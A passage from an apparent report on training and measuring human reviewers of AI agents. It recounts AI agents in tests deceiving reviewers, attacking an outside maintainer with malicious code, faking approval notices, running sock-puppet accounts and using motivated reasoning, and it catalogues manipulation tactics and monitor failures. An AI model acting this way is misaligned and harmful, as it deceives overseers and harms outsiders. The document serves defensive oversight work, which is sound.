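The agent's reasons were often poor as well. When the researchers asked the models whether the maintainer was real, they found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model tested. Most often, it argued that the maintainer was a bot because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but many human developers use these assistants and keep such a file.

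Other arguments were circular. In one, Mythos 5 reasoned that a responsible exercise would never require an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. This assumes that the exercise required the attack. The model used the premise to justify continuing, when it was a good reason to stop.

Arguments like these could easily appear in the explanation beside an approval prompt. A reviewer can test one by asking whether the fact it cites would look different if the conclusion were false. The file for coding assistants fails this test, because a real maintainer's project could contain the same file. In the evidence-accumulation model, such a fact adds no evidence, however confidently the agent presents it.

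Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern motivated reasoning, meaning that the model's conclusions depend partly on what would let it finish the task. The errors were one-sided, which supports this explanation, and less capable Anthropic models made fewer of them, which makes a simple lack of ability an unlikely cause. The researchers are less sure where the tendency comes from. They suspect that training rewarded models for completing tasks on the basis of convenient conclusions, but they had no access to the details of that training and had to rely heavily on what the models wrote about themselves. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is to review the incident separately but had not done so when AISI published these findings.

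A bad explanation can also mislead software. After a different incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors, which reads transcripts afterwards, would probably not have flagged the behaviour because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. This supports Anthropic's choice to hide the agent's prose from its automated checker. Human reviewers lose that protection if they read the explanation before the command.

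Reviewers should not be reassured by an explanation that mentions no danger. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs in AISI's replays contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

### What other models do

AISI also tested whether the behaviour was limited to one session. It built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model has already failed several times at a cybersecurity task and could reach its goal by attacking an outsider. As in the original test, the usual cyber filters were off.

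| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
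| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but their reasoning differed. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack would be wrong or outside its task.

The newer Anthropic models scored lower than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the apparent improvement would carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tools' responses were fabricated. It may have behaved differently because it thought no real person could get hurt, although the attacks were outside its instructions either way.

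Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its 200 runs and tried to influence a human reviewer in 6%. It reached its memory limit in 153 of the runs, and might have gone further with more memory.

### Tactics and the judgements they attack

A reviewer makes several judgements before she approves an action, and a tactic that influences one may not affect another. She has to work out what the action would do and how far to rely on other people's checks. She also decides whether the matter can wait, how much benefit of the doubt to give, and whether she is prepared to accept the consequences of refusing.

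| Tactic | Question the reviewer is trying to answer | How the tactic distorts her answer |
|---|---|---|
| False evidence | What will this action do? | She judges a harmless-looking version of it |
| False consensus | Has anyone else checked? | She counts one source as several |
| Urgency | Can this wait? | She overestimates the cost of delay |
| Appeal to sympathy | Was this an honest mistake? | She lowers her standard of proof |
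| Threat | What will happen to me if I refuse? | She allows an action that she knows is wrong |
| Repetition | Is it worth refusing again? | She gives in, or misses the danger once |

False evidence is hardest to detect when most of it is true. The fix for myNetwork did stop the crash, so a maintainer who tested only for the crash would have found that the change worked. The faulty code in *Looks Fine to Me* similarly passed its automatic checks, though nobody there meant to deceive. In the myNetwork case, the agent also faked a record of approval by leaving a message, styled as an automated notice, that said the project had approved the change and was about to merge it. The message was meant for the next AI agent, but a busy human could have believed it too.

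An AI agent can create a false consensus by endorsing code from accounts it controls. This exploits a sensible habit, because reviewers who lack the time or knowledge to check something themselves do well to consider what others found, provided the others checked independently. Suppose an honest checker calls safe code safe 90% of the time and malicious code safe 30% of the time. One endorsement from such a checker triples the odds that the code is safe, and a second independent one raises them to nine times the original odds. An endorsement from an account the agent controls should leave the odds unchanged, because that account endorses the code whether it is safe or not. The percentages are invented, but they show how much a false claim of independent verification can help someone who is pushing bad code.

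Agreement between separate agents may be unreliable. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task. It also left accounts and materials that later agents found and used. If several agents recommend an action, the reviewer needs to know whether they examined it separately or got their view from one another.

Urgency can pressure a reviewer into deciding before she has checked an AI system's claims, including whether the deadline is real. For example, an agent that wants to delete old branches might say that the server will run out of space in ten minutes. If that is true, waiting could do harm, so she can't dismiss every deadline as a trick. But she can ask where the deadline comes from and whether a smaller step would meet it. Deleting a few branches that she knows are hers would free some space without risking anyone else's work.

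An appeal to sympathy often takes the form of an excuse. When the agent in AISI's test claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake, it appealed to the patience that developers normally show each other. The excuse was believable because most faulty code is accidental, and most faults in an agent's work probably are too. A reviewer can accept such an excuse and still refuse the action, but she may then check the corrected version less carefully than the first. In AISI's test, the "corrected" version contained a new variant of the malicious code.

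Threats can work even on a reviewer who fully understands the action. The public attack on Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, did nothing to improve the agent's code, but it gives the next maintainer who faces such an agent a reason to hesitate before refusing. Anthropic's 2025 blackmail test used a constructed scenario, so its result doesn't show how often models threaten people at work. Teaching reviewers to recognise dangerous commands wouldn't help against a threat. They would be better prepared if their employer had promised to support them when they refuse, and if they could pass the case to a colleague.

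Repetition can work even on a reviewer who never tires. Suppose that she wrongly approves a dangerous request 5% of the time, and that her chance of a mistake is the same on every attempt. After *n* attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95^*n*

This comes to 14% after three attempts and 64% after twenty. A rule that stops the agent after three refusals therefore protects her from occasional lapses as well as pressure.

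The assumption that the reviewer's chance of a mistake stays the same is unrealistic, because each refusal may tire her or make her more suspicious. In AISI's test, once Demir had exposed the agent's code, everyone on the page had a reason to examine the next version more closely. The agent considered returning under a new identity, which would have meant that readers again had no reason to doubt it. Refusals are therefore most useful when the record of them stays with the task, so that the agent can't avoid that record by opening a new session or sending the request to a different reviewer.

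Real campaigns combine these tactics. The agent's denial was false evidence, its second account supplied false consensus, and it claimed an accident after the denial failed. This flexibility is part of why the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, considers the case the most concerning of the summer's incidents. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) points out that humans have long succeeded at using social engineering, the manipulation of people to get past security, against one another. A reviewer who has learned to spot one tactic may relax when it doesn't appear, even as the agent tries another.

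### Do the tactics work on reviewers?

The failure of the campaign against myNetwork is encouraging, but it was only one campaign against one project. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Its simulated scenarios measure how often a model tries to deceive someone, but they can't show how often a real person would give in, because the people in them are simulated too.

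The study of manipulative websites by Tang and colleagues is a little closer to a reviewer's situation, because its participants were real people and even a crude trick affected what they did. But a website can't answer an objection or invent a witness, and the participants weren't guarding anything.

An AI system that can persuade voters, donors or customers may not be able to persuade a reviewer. Someone who changes their mind about a policy or a purchase usually has no fixed standard to apply and may lose little by being wrong. A reviewer can compare the request with the task and inspect the command, and she has the authority to refuse without winning the argument. The maintainer of myNetwork, for example, closed the pull request without having to prove to two insistent accounts that they were wrong.

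In other ways a reviewer is easier to persuade than a member of the public. She often wants the agent to finish the task, so she has a motive to believe it. She may depend on the agent for most of what she knows about its work. She also makes the same kind of decision many times a day, and a single approval may let the agent do lasting damage, whereas a campaigner who persuades one voter in a hundred achieves little.

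Training and authority should make reviewers harder to mislead or pressure, but they don't guarantee it. A reviewer with full authority to refuse may still believe a false account of what the agent has done, and a well-trained reviewer may still give in to a threat. Results from members of the public are therefore a reason to test reviewers with deceptive and persistent agents, but they are a poor guide to how many reviewers would approve the action.

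## How can the quality of a reviewer's decisions be measured?

An employer can't tell from reviewers' approval rates whether they would stop a dangerous action. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who stops every dangerous action and 2.9% of the harmless ones approves about 97% of requests, and so does a reviewer who refuses 3% at random without reading any. Counting correct decisions doesn't help either, because someone who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time.

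### Why activity and confidence mislead

An employer could record how long reviewers look at each request or how many questions they ask, but reviewers can spend time and ask questions without checking anything. One interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues about long exchanges in which the human contributed little more than "yes", "no" and demands for another fix. Short instructions are just as hard to interpret, because the person writing them may have stopped thinking or may have specified the task well. The researchers also recorded gaze and heart activity in their experiment, but they caution that the same signal can accompany different mental states. A reviewer who stares at a command for a minute may be working out what it would do, or may be distracted.

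Reviewers' confidence is no more reliable a measure, because participants in that experiment were highly confident in most of the cases they got wrong. An employer can use confidence ratings only if it also knows which decisions were right.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a test in which reviewers oversee a system for a set period, and the testers record whether they detect its errors and override them correctly. Such a test needs people who can run experiments, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. The paper also describes checklists, with items such as whether the reviewer has had training and whether a stop button exists. An employer could tick every box even if its reviewers had never caught an error. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest adding the test where a checklist leaves doubt.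 This will nearly always be the case for agents that can do lasting damage.

A test of this kind needs cases with known right answers, and ordinary work supplies few of them. Some wrong approvals are discovered when something breaks, but nobody finds out what a refused action would have done. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. That is the right aim for an organisation, but serious harm is too rare to be a good measure of one reviewer, since even a careless one may go a year without an accident.

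The test must also include harmless cases, because otherwise a reviewer who refuses everything gets full marks. Putting the same command into two different tasks helps prevent reviewers from scoring well by refusing whatever looks alarming. For example, deleting every branch that fits a pattern is dangerous if the developer meant only the copies on her laptop, but it may be right if the whole team has agreed to clear the server.

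### Separating skill from caution

Signal detection theory is a method for analysing decisions that people make on uncertain evidence. In this theory, each action an AI requests leaves the reviewer with an impression of how dangerous it is. Dangerous actions leave a stronger impression on average, but a harmless action can look alarming and a dangerous one can look routine. On a graph, the impressions of harmless and dangerous actions form two overlapping bell curves. The reviewer stops an action when her impression of danger exceeds a certain level, called her criterion.

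Her sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. It measures how well she tells dangerous actions from harmless ones:

*d*′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The position of her criterion, written *c*, measures how much evidence of danger she needs before she stops an action:

*c* = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer with a *d*′ of 0 stops harmless actions as often as dangerous ones, so her decisions are worthless as a safeguard. If *c* is 0, her criterion lies midway between the peaks. If *c* is positive, she needs stronger signs of danger to stop an action, and if it is negative, weaker signs are enough.

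The two numbers can show that people with different scores are equally skilled. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives an example from a memory test that applies equally well to reviewers. One person has a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16%, while another has rates of 98% and 50%. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of case, the first gets 84% right and the second 74%. Both have a *d*′ of about 2, and their scores differ only because the second person is more willing to say yes.

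Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who check AI systems. They distinguish a person's ability to detect errors from her tendency to report an error when she sees some evidence of it, and argue that features of the task, the system and the person may affect either. They also extend the theory from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, where someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Employers of reviewers must similarly decide what the agent was allowed to do before a case can have a right answer.

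A reviewer with low sensitivity needs better information or more knowledge, whereas one who recognises danger but rarely acts on it may need more time or a manager who supports refusals. Low sensitivity can have several causes. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the relevant information was available, and whether the reviewer noticed it and interpreted it correctly.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers can illustrate the calculation. The testers' hit rate was 13.6%, and z(0.136) is about −1.10. Suppose that their false alarm rate was 3%, for which z is about −1.88. Then

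*d*′ = −1.10 − (−1.88) = 0.78

*c* = −½ (−1.10 − 1.88) = 1.49

These values would describe someone who can barely tell the two kinds of action apart and who needs strong evidence before she stops one. But the 3% false alarm rate is the rate at which other people refuse requests in ordinary use, so the example only illustrates the method. The result depends heavily on this assumption, since *d*′ would be 1.23 with a false alarm rate of 1% and 0.18 with a rate of 10%.

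Researchers who look only at accuracy can miss a change in the criterion. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others had different kinds of help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups, but people who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present. The difference was 0.19 to 0.34 on the scale of *c*, depending on the design. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same criterion as those who worked alone, but they took about 49 seconds per puzzle, compared with 29 for those who got only a recommendation.

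A "hit" in this experiment meant finding a theme, so we can't infer whether an agent's recommendation would make reviewers stop more actions or fewer. The result does give employers a reason to measure the criterion again whenever they change the review screen. Benk and Miller also report that experts are as susceptible as novices. That claim is stronger than their evidence, because the participants were members of the public who differed in how well they knew this kind of task.

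The formulas assume that both bell curves are equally wide, which is often untrue. An examiner can avoid this assumption by asking reviewers to rate each action on a six-point scale from "definitely harmless" to "definitely dangerous". The examiner then calculates the hit and false alarm rates at each possible cutoff on the scale and plots them as a curve. The area under that curve is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous action gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect discrimination. An examiner can also show two commands side by side and ask which is dangerous, so the reviewer doesn't need a criterion. That suits a classroom test, but reviewers at work have to judge one request at a time.

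Sensitivity also depends on which cases are in the test. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed some planted faults far more often than others, so reviewers who took different tests can't be compared by their *d*′. An agent that tries several ways to hide its behaviour may also find one that the test left out.

### How cautious should a reviewer be?

Sensitivity measures a reviewer's skill, but the right criterion depends on how common danger is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, as before, then out of 100,000 actions the reviewer in the worked example would stop about 14 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 3,000 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only about 0.5% of her stops would be justified. Even if she caught all 100 dangerous actions, the figure would rise only to about 3%. A manager who judges reviewers by how often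 their stops are justified will therefore teach skilled and unskilled reviewers alike to stop fewer actions.

It is better to work out when stopping has the lower expected cost. Allowing an action is costly if it is dangerous, and stopping it is costly if it is harmless. Leaving aside processes that do damage when they halt halfway, the reviewer should stop an action when

P(dangerous, given the evidence) × cost of a miss > P(harmless, given the evidence) × cost of a false stop

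The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence points to danger. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if the action is dangerous, divided by the probability of seeing it if the action is harmless. By Bayes' rule, the odds of danger after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. Putting that into the inequality and rearranging gives the rule: stop when

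likelihood ratio > [P(harmless) / P(dangerous)] × [cost of a false stop / cost of a miss]

Suppose a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as a false stop. If a false stop wastes a minute, a miss wastes about 167 hours, or roughly four weeks of one person's work, which is plausible for the loss of colleagues' branches. With one dangerous action in 1,000, the threshold is 999 × 1/10,000, or about 0.1. The reviewer should allow an action only if what she sees is at least ten times as probable for a harmless action as for a dangerous one. She needs a positive reason to think the action is safe, not just a lack of obvious warning signs.

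The reviewer in the worked example does almost the opposite, waiting until the evidence favours danger by roughly three to one. With equally wide bell curves, the likelihood ratio at her criterion is e^(*cd*′), or about 3.2. Her policy would be right if a miss were only about 310 times as bad as a false stop.

Making her more cautious would not solve the problem, because she is so bad at telling dangerous actions from safe ones. The table shows what reviewers with different levels of sensitivity would do if they followed the rule. It assumes that one action in 1,000 is dangerous and that a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false stop.

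| Sensitivity (*d*′) | Dangerous actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 99.96% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 98.4% | 56% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 23% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 8% |

With a *d*′ of 0.78, the best she can do is refuse nearly everything, which makes the agent almost useless. She can catch dangerous actions and still let the agent work only if she gets better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones.

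The harm from a false stop also varies. The fiftieth of the day probably does more harm than the first, because people who find the prompts a nuisance turn them off. A reviewer can also make stopping less disruptive by asking for information before she refuses. For example, having the agent list the branches it would delete takes seconds and may give her the evidence she needs.

### Scoring a confrontation

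Hit and false alarm rates treat each decision as separate and final. If an agent keeps acting or arguing, the employer also needs to know how quickly the reviewer contained it and whether she stuck to her refusal. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer and colleagues, proposes measuring whether reviewers detect and override errors, whether they follow protocol and how they perform over the long term. Measures specific to agents that resist the reviewer are still largely untested, but an employer could try several.

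The AI Act requires a stop button, or something similar, that brings a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state". An exercise can time how long a reviewer takes to achieve this. Timing should continue until the agent can do no more harm, which may require revoking its credentials and cancelling jobs it has already scheduled as well as pressing the button. In the Mythos 5 incident, AISI's staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the agent had begun its unsanctioned activity three days earlier. The time since the alert is a fair measure of the staff, while the time since the first unsanctioned action also measures the monitoring. The results must include reviewers who never stop the agent, since an average without them makes the group look better than it is. The examiner should report false stops alongside speed, because the fastest reviewers may be those who stop everything.

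Examiners can estimate the effect of pressure by counting how often reviewers reverse a correct refusal without new evidence. Suppose a developer refuses to let an agent delete some branches, and the agent replies that she has already approved it. If she then gives in, that counts as a reversal. Some reviewers will change their answer on a second look whatever the agent writes, so another group should get the same request again in neutral words. If 30% give in to the argument and 10% to the neutral repetition, pressure accounts for about 20 percentage points.

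The exercise also needs cases in which the agent produces good evidence, such as a list of branches that the developer can check herself and that includes only her own. A reviewer who still refuses is being stubborn and shouldn't score better than one who changes her mind for a good reason.

Referrals need their own score. In the framework by Gaube and colleagues, a reviewer who finds a risk that she can't deal with passes it to people with other powers, such as the system's developers. She can go wrong by keeping a case that exceeds her authority or by referring one that she could have settled. If every referral counted as a success, she could get a perfect score by referring everything. The score should also reflect whether the agent waits for a decision and whether the person who receives the case has enough information to make one. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to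 hiring, they found that two people could both have a formal duty of oversight without either taking responsibility. The examiner should therefore follow the case until somebody has decided it.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated reviewer is right in about 90% of the decisions in which she feels 90% sure. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability of danger she gave and the outcome (1 if the action was dangerous, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. If she puts the chance of danger at 10% and the action is dangerous, her score for that decision is (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, whereas an estimate of 50% would have scored 0.25. Calibration alone is not enough. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who gives every action a 0.1% chance of danger is perfectly calibrated, but her estimates don't help distinguish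 dangerous actions from safe ones.

An examiner can also record whether the reviewer looked for evidence that could have settled the case. Before the exercise, the examiner must list checks that would give different results for a safe and a dangerous action. In the branches example, the list would include finding out which names the pattern matches, but not asking the agent whether it is sure. The examiner then notes whether the reviewer made one of these checks, read the result correctly and acted on it. This distinguishes skill from lucky guesses and shows a reviewer who fails which step went wrong. But an expert who recognises a dangerous command on sight may lose marks for not investigating it.

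### Planted cases

Exercises show how people behave when they are ready for a test. To measure them in ordinary work, an employer can use planted cases, which are test items with known answers hidden among real requests. Airports have the most experience with this method. Their screening software adds pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of passengers' bags, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A security officer who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added a false image. If it had, she examines the bag again without the image. If not, someone searches the bag or tests it for explosives.

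Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed about 1.2 million projected threat images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who caught more of the projected threats also did better in the covert tests. An officer who scored one standard deviation higher on the images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. From the average pass rate of 79%, an increase of that size would give roughly 85%.

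Planted cases also make targets less rare. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and an employer adds 20 planted cases to every 1,000 requests, about 2% of the requests a reviewer sees should be stopped. That is about 20 times the natural rate, which should reduce the tendency to miss rare targets. Planted cases also give her feedback that her work rarely provides. But they measure her criterion only while they are in use, and if the employer withdraws them, she may drift back to approving everything.

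The score can be misleading in several ways. Buser and colleagues cite earlier research in which officers at one international airport judged about a third of the false images unrealistic. In their own study, officers caught a larger share of false images than of real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that an officer would find 90% of real weapons. Average scores also rose over the four years, perhaps because the officers became more skilled or because they came to recognise the images. As more officers neared the maximum, the scores became less useful for telling good officers from very good ones.

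The airport could not calculate a usable false alarm rate because the system recorded only totals, and officers reject many bags for reasons such as oversized bottles of liquid. Similarly, a developer may refuse a safe command that an agent requests because she has changed her mind. Asking for a reason with each refusal would help to separate these refusals from false alarms.

Immediate feedback may lead an officer to conclude wrongly that a suspicious bag is safe because it contained no false image. A reviewer of agents might make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real attack as another test. Both mistakes are a reason to require the same response to every suspicious case until someone has resolved it.

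The method carries over to approval prompts reasonably well, and Anthropic's experiment in effect planted one case per tester. The software must block a planted command even if the reviewer approves it. Realistic cases are harder to create than at an airport, because a gun is forbidden in any cabin bag, but a command may be dangerous in one task and routine in another. Someone therefore has to fit each planted case to the work in progress. Each planted prompt also tests only one decision. Airports therefore also use covert tests, which cover hand searches and the rest of the procedure. Testing how reviewers respond to an agent that argues or conceals its work similarly requires a longer exercise.

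### How many cases are enough?

A reviewer who catches 10 of 20 planted cases has a measured hit rate of 50%, but her true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Someone with a true rate of 30% would catch 10 or more about one time in twenty. If she catches 100 of 200, the range narrows to about 43% to 57%.

False alarm rates raise a similar problem. If she stops none of 20 harmless cases, her measured rate is zero, and z has no finite value at zero. Wixted recommends replacing zero with 0.5 divided by the number of cases, which gives 2.5% here and, with a hit rate of 50%, a *d*′ of 1.96. But a reviewer with a true false alarm rate of 14% would also stop none of the 20 in about one test in twenty, and with the same hit rate her true *d*′ would be near 1.1. Employers can reduce this uncertainty at little expense by checking a large sample of refusals from ordinary work, since nearly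 all real requests are harmless.

Comparing individuals takes more cases still. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in performance and not chance. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 false images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Depending on the half-year, that took between 159 and 324 images. The reliability of a longer or shorter test follows from the Spearman–Brown formula, in which *r* is the reliability of the original test and *k* is the new length divided by the old:

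new reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If 100 cases give a reliability of 0.7, then 20 cases give about 0.32, so roughly two-thirds of the differences between scores would be due to chance. Reviewers of agents may differ in skill more than trained airport officers do, in which case fewer cases would be enough, but nobody has established how many. If 2% of requests are planted, a reviewer needs to handle 5,000 requests to see 100 planted cases, which takes 50 working days at 100 requests a day.

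An employer can learn about a whole team much sooner. Twenty reviewers who see 20 cases each produce 400 answers, although these carry less information than answers from 400 different people because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The planted faults should also vary, or the result may depend on one that happens to be easy. An employer needs about 90 independent answers to dangerous cases before a training course and another 90 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 70%.

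## How is a scenario or role-play exercise built and run?

A reviewer learning to handle an agent that argues, finds supporters or changes its story needs to practise on a longer case than a single planted prompt. In a scenario exercise, the organisers prepare such a case, let it unfold as the reviewer responds, and introduce new events or information, called injects. In the best-documented AI exercises, officials and policy experts discuss a national crisis, which is very different from a reviewer's work. Advice on designing exercises for reviewers therefore rests mainly on reasoning from the mistakes reviewers make, and employers should test it as they use it.

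### Four formats

| Format | What it trains best | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop discussion | Knowing who decides and whom to call | Noticing danger without help |
| Simulator with the real review screen | Reading requests and using the controls at working speed | Answering an agent that adapts |
| Live role-play | Holding to a correct refusal, and giving it up for good evidence | An identical test for every trainee |
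| Unannounced drill | Responding when nobody expects trouble | Room to experiment and fail |

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes a case and the participants discuss what they would do. The format costs little and suits questions about authority, such as who may stop an agent at night and who can restore the branches it has deleted. But the facilitator has to tell the group about the dangerous command, so participants don't practise spotting it. They can also easily say they would refuse the command, because no agent is arguing with them.

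A simulator shows requests on a copy of the real review screen, but the agent's actions have no effect outside the exercise. The copy has to include the real screen's faults. If long commands are cut off on the real screen, they should be cut off in the simulator too, so that reviewers practise opening the full text. A simulator's weakness is that its prewritten agent can't answer objections the writers didn't foresee.

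In live role-play, a person or a model plays the AI system. A person can adapt to whatever the reviewer writes, but two trainees won't get the same test, and refusing a colleague may feel different from refusing a machine. A model can play the part all day and reply at the speed of a real agent, but it may invent facts that change the right answer. For example, it may claim that the security team has given permission when the reviewer can't check. The organisers should therefore give the model a fixed list of facts and read the transcript before scoring anyone.

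An unannounced drill takes place during ordinary work, so it can test whether reviewers notice trouble they aren't expecting and whether the engineer on call answers the phone. It is the riskiest format, because someone who believes the fake incident is real might shut down a real server or alert customers. One person who knows about the drill has to watch it throughout and be able to end it. Staff should agree to drills beforehand, without being told when they will happen. If drills are frequent, reviewers may start to dismiss real incidents as drills, just as they may with planted cases.

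It makes sense to use these formats in roughly this order, because a drill is a poor use of time if the team has never decided who may stop the agent.

### Designing the exercise

The organisers should start with one decision that reviewers get wrong, such as whether new evidence justifies approving a change they have already refused. People can repeat a decision this narrow and get better at it, but "dealing with a rogue agent" is too broad to practise. An employer's own near misses are a good source of cases because they involve that workplace's tools and pressures.

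Next, the organisers write down the right answer at each point, any other acceptable answers and how they will score them. If they leave this until after the exercise, they may excuse a mistake because it seemed reasonable at the time. Trainees and scorers need the same written rules about what the agent may do. Two experts should then work through the case separately, using only what the trainees will see. If they disagree, the case is ambiguous and needs rewriting.

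Each inject should test one judgement. An endorsement from an unknown account tests whether the reviewer mistakes it for an independent check, and a deadline tests whether she can work out what waiting would cost. If both arrive at once and she gives in, the organisers can't tell which one persuaded her. They also need to plan for a reviewer who approves a dangerous change early on. Later injects can't test whether she maintains a refusal she never made, so the story needs to give her another chance to refuse without revealing her mistake.

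Introducing injects (scripted events) at fixed times makes it easier to compare reviewers, but if one arrives every four minutes, reviewers learn when to expect trouble. Uneven gaps filled with harmless requests are closer to real work. A short exercise still can't reproduce the boredom of a long shift, so an employer worried about fading attention will learn more from test cases planted in reviewers' normal work.

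Trainees should see only what they would see on screen in their real work. AISI's staff could read the plans of the agent that attacked myNetwork, but the maintainer had only the code and the comments. Showing trainees an agent's private reasoning would prepare them for the staff's job instead of the maintainer's. However, the organisers must leave trainees at least one check that could settle the case, and enough time to make it.

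As in any test of reviewers, dangerous requests need harmless look-alikes. Some deadlines should also be real, and the agent should sometimes be right.

During the exercise, the facilitator plays everyone the reviewer might contact and tells her only what each person would know. A second organiser notes what she does and when. Neither should react to her choices, since even a raised eyebrow may change her answer. Everyone also needs to know a phrase that ends the exercise at once, in case someone becomes distressed or a real incident begins.

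In the debrief, the facilitator goes through the reviewer's decisions in order and asks what she saw and how she interpreted it. The facilitator reveals the answer only afterwards, because people who know how a situation ended find it hard to remember how uncertain it looked earlier. A correct refusal deserves as much discussion as a mistake, because the reviewer may have refused for a reason that would fail next time.

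At the end of AI crisis exercises run by RAND, a research organisation that advises governments, the facilitator asks participants to judge their first responses now that they have seen how the crisis developed (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Some groups also work out what could have prevented the crisis.

The reviewer then repeats the exercise with a different story. She faces the same kind of decision, but the setting, the names and the kind of file change. If she does better only when the old story returns, she has learned that story rather than how to make the decision. Some repeats should also reverse the right answer, so she can't succeed by copying what worked last time.

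### A 30-minute example

The following exercise is invented and draws loosely on the myNetwork campaign. An agent maintains a company's billing program. The reviewer can approve or refuse the agent's requests, stop the agent, or refer a case to the security engineer on duty. Under the written rules, only that engineer may permit code that downloads a program from outside the company and runs it. The reviewer also learns from the rules that the server keeps a log the agent can't edit.

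| Minute | What happens | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent asks to run the project's usual tests. | Approve. |
| 2 | It asks to delete a folder of temporary files that it made that morning. | Check the folder's name and contents, then approve. |
| 4 | It submits a change that stops the program crashing on invoices with no address. One of the 60 lines downloads a script from an outside site and runs it. | Refuse, and name the line. |
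| 9 | It submits the same change again and calls the script a routine compatibility tool. | Refuse again, because the code is the same and the engineer hasn't permitted it. |
| 12 | Two unfamiliar accounts post that they have tested the change and that it works. | Keep the refusal. Look up the accounts, both of which are a day old, and ask what they found in the download line. |
| 16 | The agent warns that the invoices go out at minute 30 and that the crash will stop them. | Ask the billing manager, who confirms the deadline. Tell the agent to submit the crash fix without the download. |
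| 20 | It submits the fix alone. | Read the whole new version, then approve. |
| 24 | It asks to release "the approved version". The project page now shows her approval beside the original change, download included. | Compare the page with the server's log, which shows that she refused. Refuse the release, stop the agent, save both records and refer the case. |
| 27 | The security engineer asks what happened and whether anything is still running. | Report the two versions and the altered page. Find and cancel the release that the agent scheduled for minute 29, and ask the engineer to release the safe version. |
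| 30 | The organisers end the run. | Begin the debrief. |

The deadline at minute 16 is real. A reviewer who has learned to treat all urgency as manipulation would block the invoices, while one who gives in to the pressure would release the download. The reviewer can meet the deadline safely because the crash fix doesn't need the script. Minute 20 tests whether she can still approve good work from an agent she has reason to distrust.

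If she approves the dangerous change at minute 4 or 9, the organisers record a miss and send her a notice that a failed build has returned the change to her queue. Builds fail for many reasons, so the notice doesn't reveal the miss, and she can still face the supporters and the deadline.

At minute 24, the reviewer needs to compare the page with a record that the agent can't change. If the real workplace has no such record, the employer should create one before it runs the exercise.

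The run contains three harmless requests and three dangerous ones. Six requests are far too few to grade a reviewer, but they can show where the reviewer's reasoning goes wrong.

In the repeat, the agent might manage payroll and ask to send staff records to an outside firm. The supporters could be two real employees who each checked the firm's contract and can show what they found. The security engineer could also confirm that the transfer is permitted, so that approving it is the right decision.

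### Exercises on AI crises

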